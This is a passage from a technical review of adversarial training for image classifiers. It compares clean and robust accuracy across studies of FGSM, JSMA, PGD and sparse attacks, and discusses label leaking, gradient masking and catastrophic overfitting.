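The 19 comes from inputs on which the strong feature points to one label and the weak features, taken together, point to the other. This happens on 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and on 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two situations, because the attack makes the weak features look like those of the other label. If it follows the strong feature in a fifth of these cases, it gets 1% of clean inputs wrong (a fifth of 5%) and 19% of attacked inputs right (a fifth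 of 95%). If it always follows the strong feature, it scores 95% on both.

This conflict is part of the task itself, so more training data would not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal p. With p = 0.95, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by between four and five points.

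They looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. The accuracy figures for this experiment are less reliable. The robust classifier is listed at 70.05% on clean test digits and 74.65% on attacked ones, but accuracy can't be higher under attack if the attacker is allowed to leave a digit unchanged.

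### When adversarial training helped

Tsipras and colleagues also trained deep networks on pictures altered with PGD, an iterative version of FGSM. Some training batches contained only altered pictures, and others were half clean, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' original method.

| Dataset and ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Half clean, half altered | Altered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% |
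| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 99.22% | 98.99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% |

Adversarial training raised clean accuracy only on MNIST at the smallest step, and the larger of the two gains was 12 more correct digits out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, even a step of 2/255 lowered clean accuracy by at least two points. Including clean images in training at 8/255 recovered about five points, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%, so the mixture mostly exchanged robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

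The effect also depended on the size of the training set. With few training pictures, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but as the set grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss. Tsipras and colleagues thought that small training sets contain too little information to train a good classifier by ordinary means, so the noise acts as a useful regulariser. The larger gains for weakly augmented transformers fit this explanation.

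### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

An invented task can show that a conflict between robustness and accuracy is possible, but not that it exists in photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether pictures from different classes are ever close enough for the noise to make them identical. As with the MNIST digits, this requires the two pictures to lie within 2ε of each other in L∞.

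They searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The four included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones, such as dog and bird.

| Dataset | Closest test and training picture | Closest pair within the training set | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |
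| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

These distances leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures. All of them are larger than 2ε.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each class and assigns the picture to the closest class. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the picture's own class is still the closest. For the CIFAR-10 training pictures, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual ε.

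They replied to Tsipras and colleagues that the synthetic task violates this condition. Its inputs come from normal distributions, which are unbounded, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. The bound also applies only when ε is at least 2η, whereas the ε normally used for real images is much smaller than the gaps between classes.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a sample from the invented task would pass the same distance test. Among 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and the test requires a gap of only 0.12 when ε is 0.06. Yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on new inputs from that task. Separation between the available pictures therefore proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists for those pictures, but accuracy and robustness could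 still conflict on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not cover the full distribution, though they expected pictures close to another class to be rare.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, pointed out that if noise is too faint for people to perceive, a person is already a robust and accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network that had to see as people do would lose that advantage.

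Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which the sign of one input value always gives the label, so a learning algorithm can reach perfect clean accuracy. Every task in the family also has a perfectly robust classifier, but the paper's "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that an algorithm may be unable to learn it from examples.

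### What happens on new pictures

In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labelled 93.81% of clean test pictures correctly, and an adversarially trained one 83.51%. But the adversarially trained network labelled 99.84% of its clean training pictures correctly. It had enough capacity to fit both clean and altered training pictures, and lost accuracy mainly on pictures it had not seen. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss comes from poor generalisation under current methods and is not inherent to robustness.

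Results with dropout, the regulariser that Goodfellow and colleagues had used in 2014, support this view. On SVHN, dropout raised the best clean accuracy among the robust networks from 92.39% to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training with dropout. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy after adversarial training rose only to 85.20% and most of the gap remained.

Yang and colleagues also tested TRADES, a training method that makes the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a network's errors under attack into pictures it gets wrong even when they are clean and pictures it gets right until the attack pushes them across the decision boundary. A setting, β, controls how heavily training penalises the second kind of error.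 When Yang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6 on Restricted ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 79.90% to 82.13%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.27% to 88.92%.

### How correct extra examples can mislead

Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the training set grew, as would be expected if the problem is generalisation. They explained the loss with an example in which every label is correct and a perfect robust model exists.

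A linear model has to learn weights for three inputs. The true weights for the first two are 1 and 0, but the only training example is (0, 0, 1), which contains no information about either. Of the sets of weights that fit the data, the training method picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, so it sets the first two weights to 0. The first is wrong by 1 and the second is right.

Adding the example (1, 1, 0), correctly labelled 1, means the first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest solution sets each to 0.5. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. The average squared error on new inputs rises if the average squared value of their second coordinate is more than three times that of their first. The problem would disappear with enough examples to determine every weight.

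This model describes a linear predictor with one extra example, so it shows how correct labels can do harm but doesn't prove that deep networks fail for the same reason. The trend in CIFAR-10 supports it, but Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with adversarial training doing relatively worse as the data grew. They could both be right if the drop in clean accuracy first grows and then shrinks as the data grows. Raghunathan and colleagues mention theoretical work by Min and colleagues that predicts this pattern for weak attacks, though Min and colleagues tested it only in simulations.

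Their remedy, robust self-training, uses extra pictures that need no human labels. An ordinary network trained on the labelled pictures assigns labels to the unlabelled ones, and a second network then trains adversarially on both sets. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and ε at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
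| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures raised both accuracies of the adversarially trained network. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between the two networks that used them. The gap in clean accuracy between those two was 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra pictures, so over half of it remained.

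### The cost across 186 robust models

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how well an ordinary network would have done. Bunzel (2026) added this comparison in *VanillaBench* for all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust networks with a standard set of four attacks. For each model, he looked up the published clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. If he found no such figure, he used one for a related architecture.

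CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes. The gaps below are average differences in percentage points, and a negative number means the robust models did worse.

| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap, including proxies | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
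| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

With exact matches, the average loss of clean accuracy ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Bunzel also compared the robust models with the best ordinary network of any design and found average gaps of 7.7 to 29.5 points. These gaps are useful for choosing a network to deploy, but they include differences in architecture and training data, so they overstate the loss due to robustness itself.

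Bunzel reports two robust models with higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 points on the L2 track and 0.39 on ImageNet. The first was compared with a proxy, so its gain may reflect a difference between architectures. The second was compared with an exact match, but Bunzel took many of the ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe, although better weights were available for the same networks. His discussion also mentions a model that beat its proxy by 0.17 points, which does not fit his count of two.

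*VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint, and 94 of its 184 architecture matches are proxies. Some captions contradict the tables. One gives the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as 64% or lower, while the table gives a mean of 87.49%. The figures above come from the tables, which agree with one another on these points.

Even an exact match controls only for architecture. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track used extra training data, which probably makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it would with equal data. The ordinary models' accuracies come from published papers and model collections, so the two networks in a pair may also have had different training recipes.

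The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the averages reflect several years of work more than the state of the art in 2026. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

These results give little direct evidence about training on FGSM or JSMA images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) notes that adversarial training typically uses PGD, so most of the models probably learned from multi-step attacks. Even so, the paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as a persistent problem.

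### A smaller dose of noise for borderline pictures

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by using less noise on borderline training pictures, which the network labels correctly but an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual ε. Cutting the noise on these pictures to that tenth improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. Reducing the noise on the other pictures seriously weakened the network's robustness.

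Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed amount of noise for borderline pictures. It also makes two augmented versions of a picture, attacks both and blends the attacked versions. An added loss term trains the network to match its prediction for this blend to its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions.

| Network and dataset | Standard adversarial training, clean / robust | New method, clean / robust |
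|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |

Each figure is the average of three runs. Both accuracies rose in every row, so the method did not trade one for the other. However, the larger network's 0.05-point gain in clean accuracy is well within the variation between runs. The best competing method tested on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 had already reached 83.42% clean accuracy.

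They did not include an ordinary network in this comparison, but Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Compared with that figure, standard adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10.1 points, and the new method recovered about 0.8 of them.

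## What is particular to training on FGSM and JSMA examples

Training on FGSM images takes much less computation than training on multi-step attacks such as PGD, and it often leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. But a network can do well on both clean and FGSM images without resisting stronger attacks. In that case, its clean accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses by becoming robust.

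### The share of noisy pictures in a batch

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small datasets such as MNIST to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 in batches of 32 images and replaced some in each batch with altered copies. They drew a new ε for each altered image, up to 16/255 and averaging about 6/255, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε.

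They preferred targeted FGSM, where the target is the label to which the network gives the lowest probability. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures altered with this attack.

| Altered pictures per batch of 32 | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
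| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

The rise from 78.2% to 78.3% is about 50 of the 50,000 test pictures and could easily be chance, but the fall to 76.3% is too large to be chance. Raising the number of altered pictures from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and hardly changed accuracy on altered pictures, so Kurakin and colleagues chose 16.

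Kurakin and colleagues gave each altered picture 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. If they used that weight for the whole table, the four altered pictures made up only about 4% of the loss, yet accuracy at 8/255 rose from 27.8% to 69.4%.

Robustness gained this easily is suspect, and it largely disappeared under an iterative version of the same attack. At 16/255, a network trained with 16 altered pictures per batch correctly labelled 1.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Even at 2/255, the figures were only 29.1% and 23.3%.

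Clean accuracy fell on ImageNet, although it had risen on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that regularisation did not help on ImageNet because leading networks of the time still made many mistakes on their own training pictures. The noise could raise training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. A deeper version of the network lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy instead of 0.8, which fits the explanation but is too small a difference to be strong evidence for it.

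### Noise that gives away the label

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM itself, the network did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

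The attack raised accuracy by 12 points instead of lowering it, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the noise, so the noise can carry information about that label. In the four-pixel model with weights (2, −1, 3, −2), FGSM always changes an A picture in the pattern (−, +, −, +) and a B picture in the pattern (+, −, +, −). Anyone who recognised the two patterns could name the label without looking at the original picture.

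A linear model cannot use this pattern, because it always pushes the model's score the wrong way, but a deep network can learn to use it as a clue to the true label. The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used attacks that do not need the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their noise is more varied and harder to recognise.

They then re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM digits. At ε = 0.3 it leaked 79 of 10,000 labels, meaning it read those digits correctly only when the attack had used the true label. The leak had gone unnoticed because it was too small to raise accuracy on altered digits above clean accuracy.

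Clean pictures contain no such clue, so learning to detect it does not help clean accuracy. In a comparison after 90,000 training steps, an ordinary network scored 76.8% on clean pictures. Training on FGSM lowered the score by 1.9 points to 74.9%, while training on the very similar least-likely-label attack lowered it by 0.5 points to 76.3%. Training with random noise of ±ε gave 76.5%.

Label leaking could plausibly explain the difference, though Kurakin and colleagues did not test this. The difference also shrank with longer training at a lower learning rate, to the 0.7 points between the two rows above. Still, some of the loss in clean accuracy from FGSM training may come from this flaw in the method and be unrelated to robustness.

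### Gradient masking

Networks trained on the least-likely-label attack also failed against iterative attacks, which label leaking cannot explain. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found another reason. Single-step training minimises the loss on the pictures the attack produces, and a network can do this in two ways. It can keep the loss low everywhere within ε of a picture, which is real robustness, or its loss can curve so sharply around the picture that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. In the second case, the attack produces weak noise, so the training loss is low even though damaging noise of the same size still exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

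Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction to get away from the curved region, then computed the gradient and took a step of ε/2 along its sign, so no pixel changed by more than ε in total. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256, with the least-likely-label attack used for the two middle columns. The last column gives the worst result from attacks they computed on other networks and transferred.

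| Network and training | Clean error | One-step attack | Random step first | Transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 40.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 34.5% |

The random step raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the first two columns of figures suggest that training made the model robust without any loss of clean accuracy. An attack with two gradient steps produced an error of only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient.

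The adversarially trained Inception v3 had a larger gradient on average than the ordinary version (0.17 against 0.10). Noise computed on it also did less harm to other networks. Inception v4 had an error rate of 31.1% with this noise, compared with 39.2% with noise from the ordinary version. The adversarially trained network therefore had gradients that produced weaker noise, in addition to recognising the attack's noise.

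Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of the noise with other networks that stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken that noise by changing its own gradients. With two of these fixed networks, Inception v3's worst error on transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, but its clean error rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. Inception ResNet v2's clean error rose to 20.2%.

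So clean accuracy fell once the noise was harder to evade. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the new networks also trained for longer and with smaller batches. The new networks remained about as vulnerable as before to an attacker with full access who used the random step or an iterative attack.

### How single-step training collapses

The switch from real to false robustness can happen suddenly partway through training. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this, now called catastrophic overfitting, in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020). *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) summarises the evidence on how it happens.

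Early in training, the loss rises fairly steadily as a picture moves in the FGSM direction, so the full step lands near the worst point within reach. Training on that point makes the network more robust to both FGSM and PGD. Later, a sharp peak in the loss forms partway along the FGSM direction, and the loss drops again before the full step. FGSM then lands past the peak, on a picture that the network already labels correctly. From then on, training supplies only easy examples and does not lower the peak, which PGD can find because it takes shorter steps.

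Kim and colleagues (2021) observed the peak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that the gradients at neighbouring points are no longer aligned after the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues saw the gradients grow by several orders of magnitude.

Within a few weight updates, accuracy on one-step attacks then jumps to nearly 100% and accuracy on multi-step attacks falls to zero, according to *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025). Clean accuracy becomes erratic but often ends up higher than in a network that stays robust. In a comparison by de Jorge and colleagues over 30 epochs (passes through the training set), plain FGSM training collapsed sometime between epochs 8 and 16, while a version with a random start lasted beyond epoch 22.

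De Jorge and colleagues' method, N-FGSM, usually avoids the collapse. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to every pixel, takes a full FGSM step from there, and does not clip the result to within ε of the original image. The table compares it with FGSM on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer ResNet. Robust accuracy is accuracy against AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, at the ε used in training.

| ε | FGSM, clean | FGSM, robust | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust |
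|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.59% | 65.99% | 88.36% | 66.06% |
| 6/255 | 85.17% | 54.00% | 84.56% | 53.94% |
| 8/255 | 86.62% | 0% | 80.36% | 44.36% |
| 10/255 | 83.35% | 0% | 75.81% | 36.73% |
| 12/255 | 78.51% | 0% | 71.03% | 30.45% |
| 16/255 | 75.88% | 0% | 62.86% | 19.00% |

Up to 6/255, the two methods perform almost the same. At 8/255, FGSM training loses all its robustness and its clean accuracy goes up. In each of the last four rows, the collapsed network's clean accuracy is 6 to 13 points higher, so anyone who compared only clean accuracy would choose it.

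The contrast was greater with VGG-16, an older design. When ε increased from 8/255 to 10/255, clean accuracy rose from 73.39% to 82.6% and robust accuracy fell from 44.0% to 0.07%. On ImageNet, FGSM training gave nearly the same clean accuracy at 4/255 and 6/255 (48.50% and 48.55%), while robust accuracy fell from 25.86% to 0.08%. The random-start version stayed robust at 6/255, and its clean accuracy was 47.67%, less than a percentage point lower.

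Researchers disagree about why random noise helps. Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM begins at a random point within ε, takes a step of 1.25ε and then clips the total change to ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start works mainly by shortening the average perturbation, so that the loss stays nearly linear over that distance. The perturbation's average squared L2 length is about 0.79 times that of plain FGSM. But for N-FGSM it is 2.33 times, and N-FGSM prevents collapse at larger ε than the random start does, so a shorter perturbation cannot be the whole explanation. De Jorge and colleagues think that training on strong random noise keeps the loss surface smooth.

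### Larger training steps on CIFAR-10

Training a network on stronger noise than attackers can use might give it some margin. De Jorge and colleagues tested this by training at three values of ε and always attacking at 8/255, using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. They included Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, which penalises disagreement between neighbouring gradients. They also included Kim and colleagues' method, which also checks shorter steps along the attack's direction. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over three runs.

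| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.41% / 0% | 80.60% / 0% | 77.14% / 0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.05% / 46.08% | 65.22% / 0% | 76.66% / 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 89.02% / 33.01% | 88.35% / 27.36% | 90.45% / 9.28% |
| GradAlign | 81.90% / 48.14% | 73.29% / 50.60% | 61.30% / 46.67% |
| N-FGSM | 80.58% / 48.12% | 71.46% / 50.23% | 63.18% / 46.46% |

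The robust accuracy of random-start FGSM training fell from 46.08% to zero when ε rose to 12/255. Its clean accuracy at 12/255 varied by about 23 points between runs, so the average of 65.22% has little meaning. Kim and colleagues' method had the highest clean accuracy in every column. Its clean accuracy was highest, at 90.45%, where its robust accuracy was lowest.

GradAlign and N-FGSM, the two methods that did not collapse, gained little from the larger step. At 12/255, GradAlign gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy but lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy, and N-FGSM's results were about the same. At 16/255, both were less robust than at 8/255, and their clean accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower. De Jorge and colleagues concluded that a training ε equal to that of the expected attack gives the best balance.

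N-FGSM can also collapse if its random noise is too weak for its step size. With random noise of up to ε, raising the step size from 1.25ε to 1.5ε reduced robust accuracy from 49.68% to zero.

N-FGSM did not collapse during much longer training, but its robustness gradually declined. Robust accuracy fell from 48.48% at the best point of a long run to 36.56% at the end, while clean accuracy again rose, from 80.8% to 83.18%.

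### Single-step training on sparse noise

Zhong and colleagues studied whether single-step training fails in the same way when the attack, like JSMA, changes only a few pixels. They used CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels by any amount. Their training noise came from a newer gradient-based attack, introduced in *Sparse-PGD* (2024), rather than from JSMA.

After one-step training, their network correctly labelled 77.5% of clean pictures, 90.4% of pictures under the one-step attack, and none under a strong combination of sparse attacks. FGSM training produces the same pattern, including the higher score on attacked pictures. When they let the attack change 120 pixels during training, clean accuracy fell to 32.5%, accuracy under a 20-pixel one-step attack was 67.6%, and accuracy under the strong attacks was still zero. So with sparse noise, clean accuracy does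 not reliably stay high when training collapses, and it swung widely throughout training.

The cause seems to differ as well. FGSM fails after a collapse because its step is the wrong length, and a shorter step in the same direction can reach the peak. Zhong and colleagues tried the equivalent for sparse noise by scaling it to between 10% and 80% of full strength, but the first network's accuracy never fell below 69.1%. They concluded that the one-step attack had picked the wrong pixels, which changing the strength can't correct. As a result, GradAlign and other repairs designed for FGSM gave little or no protection.

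They also argued that sparse training is inherently less stable. After a small change in the weights, the best pixels to attack may be entirely different, so the training loss can jump.

Zhong and colleagues smoothed this loss in two ways. The first was to mix the losses on clean and altered pictures, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014. This alone raised robust accuracy only from 0% to 2.6%, so mixing in clean pictures does not prevent a collapse. The second way helped more. It replaced the fixed labels with soft ones, which spread some probability over several classes. The best one-step method combined the two with random noise.

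| Training on sparse noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step attack | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| 20-step attack, mixed loss and soft labels | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| The same, with more soft labelling and random noise | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Best one-step method | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

The comparison doesn't include a normally trained network, but Bunzel reported 93.02% clean accuracy for a normally trained ResNet-18, which is closely related to the network used here. By that rough standard, these methods lost between 3 and 11 points of clean accuracy. When one-step training works, it seems to reduce clean accuracy about as much as the most robust multi-step method does.

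*Sparse-PGD* also shows that clean accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. Two networks trained on different sparse attacks had 66.1% and 67.0% clean accuracy, but 6.5% and 41.6% robust accuracy.

### Training on saliency-map digits

Direct evidence about JSMA comes from a single small experiment. Combey and colleagues made 20,000 altered MNIST digits, 2,000 per class, each with at most 14.5% of its pixels changed. They added these to the 60,000 ordinary training digits, so a quarter of the training set was altered. They did this separately for JSMA and for their Weighted and Taylor versions of it, and trained a LeNet-5 network on each set.

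| JSMA's results on test digits | Ordinary network | Network trained with JSMA digits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reached the chosen label | 87.34% | 77.94% |
| Pixels changed in successful attempts | 44.63 | 54.48 |

Clean accuracy was 99.49% for the ordinary network and roughly 99.3% for the new ones, which Combey and colleagues called a slight loss. The loss may be smaller. They attacked only test digits that a network had labelled correctly, and they list 9,949 such digits for the ordinary network and 9,940 for the one trained with JSMA digits. A difference of nine digits in 10,000 could easily be chance. They list 9,991 for the network trained with Taylor JSMA digits. That would be a clear gain, but it contradicts the 99.3% figure and is probably a misprint.

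The training also gave little protection. JSMA still succeeded in more than three quarters of attempts, though it had to whiten about ten more pixels on average. The Taylor version succeeded in 85.08% of attempts. Because the training barely changed the network's response to the attack, we can infer little from it about how much clean accuracy a network would lose by becoming truly resistant to JSMA.

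Combey and colleagues made the adversarial digits once and did not update them as the network changed, so this was not adversarial training in the strict sense. One obstacle to updating them is time. In large batches, their attacks took about 250 seconds to perturb 1,000 digits towards each of the nine wrong labels. At that rate, attacking all 60,000 training digits towards one wrong label each would take nearly half an hour per epoch, and they trained their ordinary network for 20 epochs.

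The experiment used one small network and one easy dataset, and Combey and colleagues reported no repeated runs. They did not train a network on digits with randomly placed white specks, which would have shown whether JSMA's choice of pixels matters. They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network but did not retrain it on the adversarial images, so the effect of JSMA training on clean accuracy for colour images is unknown. The sparse-noise results of Zhong and colleagues are the nearest substitute.

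## Whether visible noise is what moves the decision boundary

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022) argue in *LADDER* that FGSM and JSMA leave a lot of noise in images, and that training on these noisy images can reduce clean accuracy by shifting the decision boundary so far that ordinary images end up on the wrong side. They illustrate the shift with a diagram rather than measurements from trained networks.

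A larger ε makes noise easier to see and usually lowers clean accuracy, so visible noise could plausibly be what moves the decision boundary. But ε could cause both effects without either causing the other.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose every input is a single number. Class A makes up 70% of the data, and its inputs are all 0. Class B makes up the other 30%, and its inputs are all 0.5. The classifier labels an input B if it is above a threshold, and an attacker can move an input by up to ε in either direction.

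| ε | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 70% | 70% |

At ε = 0.2, an attacker can raise an A only to 0.2 and lower a B only to 0.3, so a threshold of 0.25 is always right. At ε = 0.4, an A can reach 0.4 and a B can reach 0.1, so no threshold protects both classes. Moving the threshold to at least 0.4 is most robust because it protects the As, the larger class. If the threshold stays below 0.5, clean accuracy is still 100%, although the boundary has moved a long way. At ε = 0.6, protecting the As requires a threshold of at least 0.6, which puts unaltered Bs on the wrong side and reduces clean accuracy to 70%.

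Training can also lose accuracy unnecessarily. At ε = 0.4, thresholds of 0.45 and 0.6 are equally robust, so training on attacked inputs alone does not favor the more accurate one. Adding even a few clean inputs does. At ε = 0.6, however, the threshold of 0.25 gives the lower average error only if clean inputs carry more than 70% of the weight.

The effect of the noise depends on the size of ε relative to the gap between the classes, not on whether people can see it. A change of 0.2, or 51/255, would be obvious in a photograph, but here it does not reduce clean accuracy. If the Bs were at 0.01 instead of 0.5, an ε of 0.012, or about 3/255, would be enough to lower clean accuracy to 70%. That noise is fainter than the level at which people in the photograph surveys began to notice it about half of the time.

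### Clean accuracy as the training noise grows

Yang and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of the gap between classes in real pictures. No two training pictures from different classes can become identical until ε reaches about 0.37 on MNIST or 27/255 on CIFAR-10.

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained networks on multi-step attacks near and beyond these values. They compared these networks with published ones trained at the usual ε, shown in the rows for 0.3 and 8/255.

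| Dataset and training ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at the same ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98% | 91% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 98% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 75% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 33% | 16% |

On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed at 98% with training noise of 0.4, which is obvious to the eye. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found that training with noise of only 2/255, which is hard to see, lowered clean accuracy by at least two points. So the loss of clean accuracy does not depend only on how visible the training noise is.

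The gap between classes does not explain all of the lost accuracy either, because CIFAR-10 networks lose accuracy at values of ε far below 27/255. Other causes could include poor generalisation to new pictures or the removal of weak but useful features.

The two lowest CIFAR-10 results probably exaggerate the effect of ε. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network that had already been trained at 8/255 for only five more epochs at the larger ε, without the data augmentation they had used before. The direction of the trend is not in doubt, because clean accuracy with N-FGSM training also fell steeply between 8/255 and 16/255.

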